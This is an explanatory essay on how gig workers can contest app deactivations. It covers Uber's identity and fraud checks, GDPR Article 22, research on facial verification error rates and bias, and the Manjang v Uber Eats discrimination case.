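# Contesting automated decisions that cut people off from work

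## How apps decide who may work, and what contesting a decision involves

Ride-hailing and delivery apps such as Uber, Deliveroo and DoorDash hand out paid work one trip at a time, mostly to people whom the companies class as self-employed. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that about 43 million people in the European Union work through apps of all kinds. The companies, which lawyers and researchers call platforms, use software to check who is working, look for fraud and track customers' ratings. A bad result can lead to a suspension, which blocks the worker's account for a time, or a deactivation, which closes it. Both stop the worker's income from that app. Contestability is the worker's practical ability to learn the reasons for the decision, answer them and have a wrong decision reversed.

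### Where the software can stop the work

A hypothetical courier delivers meals for Uber Eats by e-bike in an American city. The checks she faces are ones that Uber describes.

To sign up, she uploaded a photo ID, gave a Social Security number, which Uber validates against tax-authority databases, and passed a criminal background check. She also added a profile photo, and Uber used software and staff to confirm that it matched the ID. Uber describes these steps in *Strengthening our processes to verify driver and courier identity in the US* (2025) and says it reruns the criminal check every year. She can also lose access if a document expires.

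At eleven she tries to go online and the app asks for a selfie. It uses facial verification, a one-to-one check of whether the new picture shows the same person as the stored one. The software turns both pictures into mathematical representations, scores how alike they are, and accepts them as a match if the score clears a set level, called the match threshold. Uber varies the timing of these checks so that nobody can predict the next one. If the photos don't match, the app immediately blocks her from going online, and Uber may deactivate her account after a review. Uber's *Understanding why drivers and delivery people can lose access to their accounts* lists poorly lit pictures and outdated profile photos that no longer look like the person among the common missteps. Facial verification software also sometimes rejects a good picture of the right person.

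She passes, and by lunchtime she is in the basement of an office tower with no phone signal, so her tap on "Delivered" registers ten minutes late. Uber treats a pattern of deliveries that take much longer than the GPS estimate, or than other couriers take, as "time-on-trip fraud". It also uses machine learning to look for signs that someone other than the owner is using an account, such as several devices linked to it. Our courier replaced her phone last week, and that harmless change can trigger more frequent selfie checks, each of which is another chance of a false rejection.

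A customer can report that the courier at the door did not look like the photo, and the courier must then verify her identity again. Customers also leave ratings, and she can lose her account if her average falls below the minimum for her city. Reports of dangerous driving, harassment or intoxication go through a separate safety process. For car drivers, the evidence in these reports can be weak. Uber warns that the smell of alcohol left by a passenger may be mistaken for a sign that the driver is impaired.

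When a courier's selfie fails, the app locks her out. In its 2025 account of the process, Uber says that when software flags fraud, trained agents finish a review "before any action is taken on the account", but it also says that the account is blocked as soon as photos fail to match. These statements are consistent only if a temporary block doesn't count as an action, which it plainly does to a courier who has just lost a Friday night's work. Uber is more direct with British drivers, telling them that a failed check leads to an immediate temporary suspension, followed by further checks.

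Uber's US page lists expired documents and failed selfie checks among the most common reasons for losing access. Its *Colorado Deactivation and Suspension Policy* (2026) instead lists expired documents and background-check problems. If either is right, a large share of lost access depends on simple factual questions, such as whether a licence is valid or a selfie shows the account holder, that a person looking at the file could often answer in minutes.

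### Why platforms run these checks

Passengers have good reason to want their driver to be the person the platform screened. Uber said it introduced selfie checks in the UK because only licensed drivers who had passed an enhanced criminal-record check should be using its accounts. In Britain, the licensing authority must also check the immigration status of anyone applying to drive a taxi or minicab, and UK Visas and Immigration's *Licensing authority guide to right to work checks* (2016) gives guidance on how to do this. Fraud also costs money, as when couriers keep the food, drivers bill for cleaning up messes that never happened, or banned workers come back under a new name.

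In Britain, recent pressure for identity checks has come from immigration enforcement. After ministers called in three delivery companies in June 2025, the government's *Delivery firms to bolster rider security checks to stop illegal working* announced that Deliveroo and Uber Eats would run more facial checks and Just Eat would move from monthly to daily checks. A 2025 act then extended the duty to prevent illegal working to online matching services, which broadly covers gig-economy workers, according to Brightmine's *Expanded right to work checks regime*. Business Quarter's *Right to Work rules change for employers* (2026) reported that the revised code of practice has applied since 1 October 2026. The draft code required businesses to have proportionate systems for confirming that the person working is the one whose papers they checked, according to ESPHR's *Draft code of practice sets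 out extension of right to work regime*. Lewis Silkin's *Preventing illegal working and right to work checks* (2026) gives the maximum penalty as £60,000 per worker.

Those sums give a platform reason to make its software strict. Letting one impostor through could cost it £60,000, while wrongly locking out a genuine courier costs it very little, since another courier picks up the order. The locked-out courier bears nearly all the harm, and unless she can contest the decision, the platform has little reason to notice the error.

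A mismatched face can mean different things in different countries. In the US, Uber bans account sharing. In the UK, self-employed couriers may send a substitute, and under Uber's *Identity verification* (2020) the company presumed that an unfamiliar face was a new substitute and gave the courier 24 hours to send in that person's details. The Home Office accepts that substitution is a legitimate part of self-employment but said a minority had used it to avoid right-to-work checks, according to Personnel Today's *Food delivery firms to enhance right to work checks*.

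### Why dismissal law seldom helps

In many countries, an employee who loses a job over a false accusation can take the employer to a tribunal and make it prove its reasons. The courier mostly can't, because on paper she runs a business and the platform is a client, which may stop buying from her. To use dismissal law, she would first have to show that she was an employee all along, which is a lawsuit in itself. Only then would anyone look at the selfie. Some workers would win that lawsuit. The European Commission estimates that platforms wrongly class one in five of these workers as independent contractors (cited in Simet and Bacciarelli).

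Winning a dispute over employment status may still not protect people from losing their work. Most American employees work "at will", meaning that the employer can let them go without giving a good reason, so being classed as an employee would not by itself protect a courier there. In the UK, the Supreme Court held in 2021 that Uber drivers were "workers", an in-between status that carries the minimum wage and holiday pay but no claim for unfair dismissal. Both groups lack a just cause standard, under which a company may remove a worker only for a proven and sufficient reason. Status also affects which complaint procedure people must use. Wang (2026), in *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work*, points out that some people who work through platforms in the EU count as business users, and must complain under a regulation on commercial relations instead of the newer rules for platform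 workers.

Mistaken deactivations seem common enough to matter. When Human Rights Watch surveyed platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those said that the company later cleared them. These are workers' own reports from one state, so the shares may differ elsewhere. Even workers who are cleared can't work on the app until the company clears them.

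### The five parts of a working appeal

Suppose Uber deactivates our courier for time-on-trip fraud, on the strength of those late taps in basements. She has time-stamped photos of the food at each door. For her appeal to succeed, five things have to be in place:

1. Notice: a message that the account is closed, with the way to appeal and the deadline.
2. Reasons and evidence: which deliveries, and what times the system recorded.
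3. A chance to answer: somewhere to send the photos, and someone obliged to look at them.
4. A decision-maker able to reverse: a reviewer who can reopen the account.
5. A remedy for lost income: payment for the shifts she missed.

A courier whose account is blocked without notice finds only that she cannot log in, and the time limit for appealing runs while she assumes her phone is at fault. If the only reason given is "fraudulent activity", she doesn't know which of several hundred deliveries to defend. A list of the disputed deliveries doesn't help if she has nowhere to send her photos, and she stays locked out if a sympathetic agent sees the photos but can't override the flag. If she wins after six weeks but gets no back pay, she has still missed the rent.

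Parts of this are familiar from legal scholarship. Marco Almada's *Human intervention in automated decision-making* (2019) is an early argument for building contestability into systems from the start. Almada holds that the people affected must at least be able to get a human to intervene, which requires the information they need to object and a channel for doing so. Lyons and colleagues later broke the procedure into steps, which *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) lists as the decision, notice of it, notice that one can contest it, an explanation, a way to start the challenge, and a review. The sequence ends there and includes nothing about money, perhaps because much of this literature concerns decisions such as a refused loan or a deleted post, where the harm does not grow each day in the same way.

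Platform workers can lose income while they appeal a deactivation. Burcea's *Real stories of unfair deactivation* retells the case of Steve McDougall, an e-bike courier in Massachusetts whom Uber deactivated for "fraudulent activity" without further explanation. His income in a good week fell from $900 to $500, and he won his appeal after several months. A loss of $400 a week comes to about $5,000 over three months. An Uber spokesperson said that the company resolves 99% of appeals within three days. That may well be true, but the figure measures only speed, since a refusal also counts as a resolution.

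Some people who are notified of a decision never appeal it. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) cites Myers West's survey of social media users, in which 245 people had chosen not to appeal, some because they did not know how and some because they expected no reply. The wording of the notice can also prevent an appeal. In most of the US, Uber classes a failed background check as a "loss of eligibility", not a deactivation, so workers generally cannot appeal it in the app. The same applies to workers whose records the checking company has confused with a stranger's.

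Disagreement is sharpest over reasons and evidence. Uber promises to give specific reasons except where that "poses a risk to other users". The exception addresses a real problem, because people who know the fraud signals can avoid them. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, argues that an explanation is not enough, because someone told that her risk score was 0.73 knows the reason but cannot check it. Stewart proposes letting people rerun the decision with changed inputs to see whether the result changes, without opening up the model. Our courier could ask whether the flag remains when the basement deliveries are removed. A fraudster could probe the system in the same way, and Stewart's partial solution is to have licensed representatives handle the high-stakes tests.

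Stewart also counted outcomes in 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions. Of the resolved cases, claimants with some access to evidence won 101 of 109, and those with none won 1 of 11. Stewart warns that this gap almost certainly reflects which cases reach court. The coding also contributes to the gap, because in borderline cases Stewart recorded partial access if the claimant could make a specific, testable claim about the system, and people who can do that tend to have better cases. Six claimants had full access but lost because a US statute shielded the defendant from liability. This finding bears more directly on couriers, because evidence helps only if some law makes the proven mistake unlawful, and there may be no such law for a self-employed courier who isn't covered by a just cause standard.

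A successful appeal also requires someone with the authority to reverse the decision. ABC7 Chicago's *More Chicago-area rideshare drivers reinstated after investigation into deactivation complaints* (2026) describes several Uber drivers who got their accounts back after asking a television station's investigative team for help. Someone could evidently reverse the decisions in those cases, and drivers should be able to reach that person without a news crew's help.

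Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue that the US should create an individual right to contest AI decisions. Possible designs range from rules, which fix notice and deadlines in advance, to standards, which grant a right to contest and leave the details for later. They also differ in whether the right is purely procedural or also gives the person grounds on which to win. Uber's Colorado policy, which the company wrote to comply with state law, resembles a rule. Uber gives drivers written notice, allows them 30 days to appeal with any evidence they choose, and normally issues a final decision within 14 days. The policy provides much less detail on the grounds for winning an appeal.

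### Article 22 of the GDPR

Europe's best-known provision on automated decisions is Article 22(1) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them (GDPR.eu, *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*).

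Article 22(2) then allows such decisions in three situations:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards;
- the person has given explicit consent.

A platform will usually argue that the automated decision is necessary for its contract with the worker. Necessity is a demanding standard, though, and in 2020 Uber Eats let British couriers choose whether software or a member of staff compared their photos, which makes it harder to argue that software alone was necessary. Consent is also a weak basis, because the GDPR requires it to be freely given and a courier who refuses may not be able to work.

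Article 22(3) requires a company that relies on contract or consent to provide safeguards. These safeguards, reproduced in Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*, must include "at least" the right to obtain human intervention, to express one's point of view and to contest the decision. Article 22(4) adds a stricter condition for sensitive data, which includes biometric data used to identify someone. Decisions may rest on such data only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest, and with safeguards in either case.

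Of the five parts, the article covers the chance to answer and the human who hears the answer. It also covers reasons by implication. *The right to contest automated decisions under the General Data Protection Regulation* reads the right to contest as a due process provision with concrete consequences for transparency, since people cannot contest what they cannot see. Sarra (2020), in *Put Dialectics into the Machine*, likewise insists that contesting a decision involves more than getting a human to intervene. The article sets no deadlines and does not mention lost earnings. Workers have to claim compensation under a separate provision, Article 82, and only for a breach of the regulation.

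If a person with real authority weighs the case before the decision, the decision is not solely automated, so Article 22 does not apply and the worker has no right to contest under its third paragraph. If a person reviews the case only afterwards, the decision was still automated, and it was lawful only if one of the three exceptions covered it. This gives platforms a motive to have someone look at the case before the decision, since even a token glance could deprive the worker of the right to contest.

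*Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), recommends considering the reviewer's authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence. An agent with a minute per case and no access to the trip records lacks capacity, whatever their job title. In *Understanding why drivers lose account access*, Uber promises British drivers "meaningful human review at all stages of our investigation process". But when a selfie check fails, the investigation begins after the suspension, so the driver loses the first evening's work because of a decision made by software alone. Drivers have since asked the Dutch courts and the Dutch regulator whether such a block is serious enough to fall under Article 22.

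## How often facial verification fails, and for whom

A failed selfie check blocks a courier at once, so it matters how often the software rejects the right person. Published failure rates for genuine users range from under 1% to 53%, mostly because researchers tested different things. The low rates come from running matching software on fairly good photographs, and the high ones from asking ordinary people to attempt a complete identity check on their own phones. The failure rate for a courier's daily selfie is probably between the two.

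### How software compares two faces

The check begins when the courier takes a picture of herself with her phone. The app may immediately reject the picture for blur or bad light and ask for another. It may also test whether a live person is in front of the camera, since a fraudster could hold up a printed photo or feed in a recorded video. This liveness test can wrongly reject a courier whose face would have matched.

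*Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) describes how software checks a courier's photo. Grother tests face software at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and vendors often advertise their NIST rankings. The software first finds the face in the picture and straightens it. A neural network then turns the face into a list of numbers, known as a template. The network normally hasn't been trained on photos of this courier. It learned from labelled photos of other people to produce similar templates for two pictures of the same person. A comparison program then scores how similar the new template is to the one from her profile photo, and the score has to reach the match threshold.

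A match score means little on its own, because each vendor uses its own scale. Grother ran two photos of John Lennon, taken about five years apart, through several algorithms. One from 2024 scored the pair 6,803.72, and one from 2025 scored it 0.4118. Both are strong matches, since fewer than one in two million pairs of strangers would score as high. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match the same photos, so a platform that hasn't updated its software may be rejecting people a current version would accept.

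### Setting the match threshold

For any threshold, the false non-match rate is the share of genuine comparisons that score below it, and the false match rate is the share of impostor comparisons that score at or above it. Raising the threshold stops more impostors and rejects more genuine users. The numbers in this table are invented, for software that scores from 0 to 100:

| Match threshold | Genuine users rejected, of 1,000 | Impostors accepted, of 1,000 |
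|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2 (0.2%) | 30 (3%) |
| 70 | 5 (0.5%) | 10 (1%) |
| 80 | 20 (2%) | 1 (0.1%) |

Better software can improve both columns at once, but with any given software the company can only choose among the rows. A British platform that moved from the middle row to the last one for fear of the £60,000 penalty would turn away four times as many genuine couriers.

A false non-match rate means very little without the false match rate, because a vendor can make it as low as it likes by accepting nearly everyone. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) complained that most reports on bias make the mistake of quoting the false non-match rate alone. The great majority of systems apply the same fixed threshold to everybody, so the researchers asked for both error rates at that threshold for each demographic group.

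### What Gender Shades tested

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) found that Microsoft's software had a 20.8% error rate when classifying the gender of darker-skinned women. Arguments about selfie checks often cite this figure, but it is not a verification failure rate.

Buolamwini and Gebru collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type on a six-point scale. In April and May 2017, the researchers ran the portraits through commercial software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classified each face as male or female. The error rates for darker-skinned women were 20.8% (Microsoft), 34.5% (Face++) and 34.7% (IBM). No product's error rate for lighter-skinned men exceeded 0.8%.

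Verification software compares two pictures to decide whether they show the same person. It has no built-in categories like those that gender-guessing software uses to sort a single picture. A program could take a woman for a man in both her profile photo and her selfie and still correctly find that they show the same person. Grother and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that people had widely cited studies of gender-guessing software against face recognition, which those studies had not evaluated. One such study, by Buolamwini and Gebru, left verification to future work.

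Their study still gives a reason to test verification on darker-skinned women, because it showed how much a good overall accuracy, such as the 93.7% Microsoft's software achieved, can hide poor results for one group. They also noted that default camera settings often expose lighter skin better than darker skin, which affects any software that uses the resulting picture.

### NIST's tests of matching software

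Grother and colleagues tested 189 face recognition algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images were American mugshots, visa photos, photos from applications for immigration benefits, and pictures taken at border crossings.

False match rates differed between demographic groups by factors of 10 to more than 100. They were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for Eastern Europeans, although several algorithms developed in China did well on East Asian faces. Women had more false matches than men. False non-matches lock out genuine workers. Their rates usually differed between groups by a factor of less than 3, but varied much more between algorithms, from below 0.5% to above 10%.

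The biggest racial gaps NIST found are in false matches, where the software mistakes one person for another. In a one-to-one check, a false match lets a stranger in, which mostly hurts the platform, its customers and anyone whose account is taken over. But if a platform searched its whole collection of photos for banned workers returning under new names, a false match could identify an innocent worker as one of them, and she could lose her job.

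The pattern in false non-matches, or wrongful rejections, also changed with the type of photograph. In mugshots, which police take with standardised equipment, Black people had the lowest rates, and Asian and American Indian people had higher ones. In border photos, which were of poorer quality, people born in Africa and the Caribbean had higher rates, especially if they were older. Grother and colleagues attributed the reversal to image quality, but warned that the mugshot result might partly reflect the time between photos. A selfie taken in a doorway is more like a border photo than a mugshot.

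Those algorithms are now at least seven years old, and the good ones have improved a great deal since. ITIF's *The Critics Were Wrong*, a think tank's reading of the NIST data, reports that even among the 2019 entries, five of the 17 most accurate had false non-match rates under 1% in every demographic group at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000.

NIST now publishes ongoing results instead of a single study. Its *FRTE Demographics*, whose tables were last updated in March 2025, gives each algorithm's best and worst false non-match rates across regions of birth. NIST measures these rates by comparing medium-quality photos from airport immigration desks with high-quality portraits, at a threshold that accepts 1 in 100,000 impostors overall. A leading algorithm can do very well on this test. *Benchmarked performance for your peace of mind*, Paravision's advertisement for its own product, reports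 a false non-match rate below 0.65% for every demographic group in NIST's June 2023 results.

False match rates still differ widely between demographic groups. NIST measures them on pairs of strangers of the same sex, age group and region of birth. This is a sensible test for platforms, since a person borrowing an account may well pick one whose owner looks similar. At a single threshold, one algorithm in Grother's 2026 slides falsely matched about 1 in 24,000 pairs of men aged 20 to 35 born in Poland and 1 in 1,550 pairs born in Ghana, a fifteenfold difference. If a platform raised the threshold for everyone until the Ghanaian rate was acceptable, it would reject more genuine workers of every origin.

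It is hard to infer a particular app's error rate from these tables. Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE* (2026) reports that the latest algorithm from Onfido, a commercial identity-check product, ranked 178th in the test that compares visa photos with border photos, up from 289th for the previous version. A platform can therefore truthfully say that NIST tested its vendor while running a much weaker version than the one the vendor advertises. The test categories mentioned in Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* also use mugshots, visa photos, border photos and kiosk photos rather than selfies taken in a hurry.

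### Complete checks on people's own phones

*A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) tested a process closer to what workers do. Researchers working with the US General Services Administration (GSA), which runs shared services for federal agencies, had 3,991 people photograph an identity card and take a selfie with their own phones, wherever they were. Each person did this for five commercial products in random order. The study counted an error whenever a product rejected a genuine person at any step.

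| Product (code name) | Genuine users rejected | Margin for group differences | Groups outside the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | ±4.5 points | none |
| Badger | 14.3% | ±7.9 points | none |
| Wombat | 14.6% | ±4.9 points | Asian American and Pacific Islander participants, rejected less |
| Dingo | 15.8% | ±5.5 points | Black participants and those with darker skin, rejected more |
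| Hedgehog | 53.1% | ±8.2 points | none |

Three of the five products used matching algorithms that NIST had tested, but even the best product rejected more than one in ten genuine people.

These rates include much more than failed face matches. A product could also reject someone because the card was out of focus, because the software mistook a live face for a fake, or because the licence had expired. Fatima and colleagues had not yet separated these causes. A courier's daily selfie involves no identity card, and she has had practice taking it. The participants also did not learn whether they had passed, so they had no reason to try again as a worker would. These differences suggest that daily checks fail much less often. However, the results may understate failures because they leave out everyone who gave up partway through the study, who may have been the people least comfortable with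 the technology.

The "none" entries in the last column are weaker evidence of fairness than they seem. Fatima and colleagues called a product equitable if every group's rate fell within the margin, which they calculated by resampling their participants to see how much group rates would vary by chance. The margin is wider for smaller groups, and only 576 participants were in the group with the darkest skin, so Badger could have rejected 22% of them, against 14.3% overall, and still counted as equitable. Badger, Wombat and Hedgehog all came close to the upper limit for that group. Hedgehog had no group outside its margin because it performed badly for every group.

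The study gives only code names, so nobody outside it can tell which company made Hedgehog. Nextgov's *GSA testing finds variations in the accuracy of digital ID verification tech* (2024) lists six companies named in a privacy assessment for the project: TransUnion, Socure, Jumio, LexisNexis, Incode and red violet. A worker whose platform uses one of these companies still can't look up its result.

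### Why failure rates may be higher at work

NIST tests algorithms on existing photographs, so its results don't measure how hard it is to take a usable one. Grother and colleagues said they had no data on how people interact with cameras and could not report on difficulty of use. Grother describes a "capture envelope", the range of conditions within which face recognition should work, including light, blur, resolution, the angle of the head, and anything that hides part of the face. The best algorithms now work well outside these conditions, though a platform may not have bought one. Given a picture of Grother in full profile, several of the best found his 2004 portrait among photographs of 12 million other people.

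Couriers often work outside these limits, and some of them much more than others:

- **Old profile photos.** Similarity scores fall as a face ages. Grother lists long-term ageing among the remaining causes of error, along with injury and very poor picture quality. For most adults a photo from two or three years ago should be fine, but a big change in weight or hair can come much sooner than that.
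- **Poor light.** NIST warns that under-exposing dark skin raises false non-matches. A dark-skinned courier taking a selfie on an unlit street in December is therefore at a double disadvantage, even if the matching software treats all groups alike.
- **Cheap phones.** A worse camera gives more blur and less detail. The GSA planned to examine whether people with newer or more expensive phones had fewer false rejections, which would matter a good deal in a workforce that buys its own equipment.
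- **Beards, helmets and head coverings.** Each can hide part of the face or change its outline. A courier can take off a helmet, but she may not be willing to remove a headscarf in the street, and a beard grown since sign-up will be there tomorrow as well.
- **Gender transition.** A worker who has transitioned since joining may look quite unlike the stored photo, and every check then compares the new face with the old one until someone updates it.

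It is unclear how much the last two raise the failure rate of current software. NIST's demographic tables divide people by age, sex and region of birth, and the GSA study divides them by age, gender, race and skin tone. Fatima and colleagues let participants give their gender as "other", but left those results out of the analysis because so few participants did.

### How small error rates add up over a year

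A courier has to pass facial verification again and again, with her income at stake each time. NIST describes a false non-match as an inconvenience that a second attempt will usually fix, which is fair for someone unlocking a phone but understates the risk to her.

Suppose she takes one selfie check on each of 250 working days, and the software wrongly rejects genuine users 0.5% of the time (its false non-match rate). If the checks are independent, her chance of passing all of them is 0.995^250, or about 29%, so her chance of at least one wrongful rejection during the year is about 71%. At a false non-match rate of 0.1%, that chance is about 22%.

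In practice, a courier's checks are not independent. The courier uses the same face, phone and profile photo every day, so whatever caused Monday's failure will probably still be there on Tuesday. If 10,000 couriers each take 250 checks a year, with an average false non-match rate of 0.5%, the software makes 12,500 wrongful rejections a year. If it makes them at random, about 7,100 couriers have at least one and hardly anybody has more than four or five. If the software instead never fails for 95% of the couriers and fails one time in ten for the other 5%, the average and the total are the same, but all the rejections fall on 500 people, who get about 25 each.

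The second case is also invented, and reality must lie somewhere between the two, but the second is more worrying for contestability. Most couriers would truthfully say that the checks work perfectly, and the platform's average would look excellent. A second attempt would help less, because the cause of the failure would often still be present. The platform might also treat a string of failures as growing proof of fraud, even though ten failures against the same bad profile photo are little more evidence than one. This matters in cases like that of Pa Edrissa Manjang, a courier in England whom Uber Eats removed after repeated mismatches.

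### How many flagged workers are genuine

When a check fails, a platform cannot use the false non-match rate alone to judge whether an impostor took it, because the likelihood also depends on how many impostors there are.

Take 10,000 checks, again as an illustration. The software catches 95% of impostors and wrongly rejects 0.5% of genuine users:

| | If 1% are impostors | If 0.1% are impostors |
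|---|---|---|
| Impostors | 100 | 10 |
| Impostors flagged | 95 | 9.5 |
| Genuine workers flagged | 49.5 | about 50 |
| Share of flags that fall on genuine workers | 34% | 84% |

The software is equally accurate in both columns. When impostors are rarer, it has fewer of them to catch, while the number of genuine workers it flags barely changes. The assumption that 5% of impostors get through is high by the standards of NIST's thresholds, but it allows for lookalikes and people who trick the camera. Catching every impostor would hardly change the result, but if the false non-match rate fell to 0.1%, with 1% impostors, only about 9% of flags would fall on genuine workers.

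A platform that says its software is "99.5% accurate" for genuine users could therefore be wrong about most of the people it blocks. It may not know its impostor rate either, because the software doesn't flag the impostors who pass. When someone is flagged, it is sensible to look for other evidence, such as documents or a live video call. Having a person compare the same two photographs adds less, because people also make mistakes when they compare unfamiliar faces.

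### When a platform publishes no error rates

A platform that publishes no error rates still almost certainly rejects some genuine workers, and on a large app even a very low error rate produces many wrongful rejections. With 100,000 workers, 250 checks each and a false non-match rate of 0.1%, the software would wrongly reject workers 25,000 times a year. The daily rate is very unlikely to be close to the 10% or more that Fatima and colleagues found, because the average courier would then fail about 26 times a year and the platform could hardly run its service.

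Between those limits, outsiders are mostly guessing. The rate depends on the vendor, the software version, the threshold, the number of retries and the pictures that workers take. Differences between groups are even harder to guess, because NIST found that Black people had the lowest rates of wrongful rejection in one set of photographs, while people born in Africa and the Caribbean had higher rates in another. If a Black courier fails repeatedly, neither the courier citing published studies nor the platform citing its vendor's place in a NIST ranking can show whether this app's software works worse on Black faces.

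Measurements from the app itself could show how often its checks fail and for whom. Grother and colleagues advise system owners to measure the accuracy of their own algorithm on their own images, and to report the threshold and both error rates for each group. A platform already has the selfies, but it may lack a reliable record of which failed checks came from genuine workers, and it may have no data on race. It could fill both gaps by inviting a sample of workers to confirm their identity in person and report their race. Counting the blocks that staff later reverse would be cheaper, but it would miss genuine workers who gave up and went to work for another app.

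## Workers locked out by face checks: Pa Edrissa Manjang and other cases

Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier, lost his Uber Eats account in April 2021 after the company accused him of sharing it and of failing a face check. He sued for race discrimination and settled in March 2024, before a tribunal had heard the full evidence. By then Uber had accepted that it gave him the wrong reasons for removing his account, that his complaint never reached the team that could review it, and that the one selfie it had counted against him probably showed him.

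### How Manjang lost his account

Manjang began delivering in Oxfordshire in November 2019, when the app did not regularly prompt couriers for selfies, according to BBC News' *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case*. In April 2020, Uber introduced its Real Time ID Check, which used Microsoft software. Manjang was soon taking selfies often, and he later complained that the app prompted him for them several times a day.

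The Employment Tribunals' preliminary judgment in *Mr P E Manjang v Uber Eats UK Ltd Others* (2022) sets out the messages Manjang received. At 9.13pm on 30 April 2021, he got an email saying that Uber had suspended him permanently because he had shared his account "on multiple occasions". Shortly before midnight, another message said he had failed a facial recognition check. Manjang denied sharing the account and replied that "your algorithm by the looks of things is racist".

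Just after one in the morning, Uber told him that his request had gone to the relevant team. At 8.58am it upheld the removal again, this time citing continued mismatches between his photos, and he asked for a human to look at them. Two hours later an agent called Ken assured him that Uber would never discriminate, told him he wouldn't get a phone call, and kept the account closed. Ken said Uber had reviewed the account and found repeated flags for improper use.

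In less than 14 hours, Uber had given Manjang three reasons: account sharing, mismatched photos and improper use. Each calls for different evidence. A courier can answer a claim of mismatched photos with a new photo or a passport, but to answer an accusation of sharing he needs to know when and where the other person supposedly logged in, which nobody told Manjang.

### What Uber later said had happened

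Uber gave a different account after Manjang went to the tribunal. According to its records, he completed 43 identity checks between September 2020 and late April 2021. Couriers could choose whether software or staff compared their photos. Manjang chose software 36 times and passed every time, and chose staff for the other seven checks and passed six.

The one failure came on 1 December 2020. Under Uber's process, a selfie failed human review if at least two of three specialists decided it did not match the profile photo. Uber then asked him to register a substitute, assuming that someone else had been delivering for him. He didn't, and a "first verification failure" went on his record.

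Nearly five months later, on 28 and 29 April, Uber's systems flagged four attempts to log in to his account, from places and at times that suggested more than one person might be using it. Uber says it then applied a rule named "McFly", according to the Employment Tribunals' *Mr P A Edrissa Manjang v Uber Eats UK Ltd Others* (2023), a later ruling in the same case. The rule closed any account that had four suspicious logins, which Uber called "Bounce" events, and a past failed identity check. Without the December failure, the four logins would not have triggered it.

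That failure was very likely a mistake. When Uber reviewed the case, privacy rules meant staff could no longer view the December selfie, so they treated the failure as unconfirmed and reopened the account on 16 September 2021. Uber later recovered the picture and concluded that, although dark, it probably did match. If Uber's account is right, people wrongly rejected Manjang, and an automated rule then removed him because of their error.

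The agents who answered his messages couldn't have discovered this, because support staff had no access to the facial verification records. The first level of support passed his complaint to the second, and neither sent it to the Incident Response Team, which handled reviews. Uber attributed this to human error. It also couldn't establish what review, if any, Ken's message was based on.

After the settlement, an Uber representative told BBC News that the check "includes robust human review" so that the company doesn't make decisions about livelihoods without oversight. Three people were supposed to look at any selfie the software rejected, and couriers could ask for a further review after losing their accounts. But the McFly rule acted on a combination of logins and an old failure, and Manjang's account was closed without anyone first considering whether that combination showed he had shared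 it.

Uber argued that the rule was not fully automated, because it relied on a check that people had done or that the courier could have asked them to do. This argument is weak because the reviewers in December had decided only whether two photographs matched, not whether to end his work, and they knew nothing of the April logins. If their judgment counted as human involvement in the removal, a company could escape the limits on solely automated decisions by feeding any earlier human decision into its software. The judge described the decision to deactivate as automated, though the tribunal was not ruling on data protection law.

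### What Manjang would have had to prove

Before suing, Manjang had to notify the state conciliation service, which he did in July 2021. Uber restored his account in September without messaging him, although it says he was back online about half an hour later. He filed his claim on 1 October. The App Drivers and Couriers Union (ADCU) said in a statement that Uber had reinstated him after he filed the case. According to the dates in the judgments, Uber reinstated him about two weeks before he filed, but after he had started the legal process.

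He brought three claims under the Equality Act 2010. Harassment covers unwanted conduct related to race that violates someone's dignity or creates a hostile environment. For this claim, he relied on the false accusation, the messages and, later, the number of checks. Victimisation means treating someone badly because they have complained of discrimination. Uber accepted that his messages about a racist algorithm were complaints of discrimination, but said it had treated him the same before and after he sent them.

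The central claim was indirect discrimination, which concerns rules that apply to everyone but harm one group more than others. The claimant doesn't have to show that anyone meant to discriminate. The claim has four steps:

1. The company applies a "provision, criterion or practice", such as requiring a selfie check before work.
2. The practice puts people of the claimant's race at a particular disadvantage compared with others.
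3. It puts the claimant at that disadvantage too.
4. The company cannot show that the practice is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim.

The claimant has to prove the first three, and the company has to prove its defence at the fourth. Manjang did not need to explain why the software worked less well on Black faces, if it did. The Supreme Court held in an earlier case about a Home Office exam that a claimant must show that the practice causes the disadvantage, for both the group and the individual, but not why.

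He most needed data for the second step. If a platform had 1,000 Black couriers and 9,000 white ones, and failed checks led to the removal of 20 Black couriers and 90 white ones, the removal rates would be 2% and 1%, so Black couriers would be twice as likely to lose their accounts. The platform could work this out from its own files if it knew its couriers' race. A courier can see only his own removal, and the raw counts might even suggest that Black couriers do better, because more white couriers were removed.

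In February 2022 Manjang's lawyers asked Uber for the pass rates of its computer and human checks, the trigger for the December check, and the reviewers' training and ethnic backgrounds. Uber sent some material in March but maintained that it had no duty to disclose anything at that stage. Without the pass rates, Manjang had to rely on research about other systems. Published studies could make a racial disadvantage plausible, but they couldn't establish one in Uber's checks because rejection rates vary so much with the software and the photographs. According to the BBC, Microsoft had admitted that its face recognition worked less well for people from ethnic minorities. This is stronger evidence, but it doesn't give the error rate in Uber's app.

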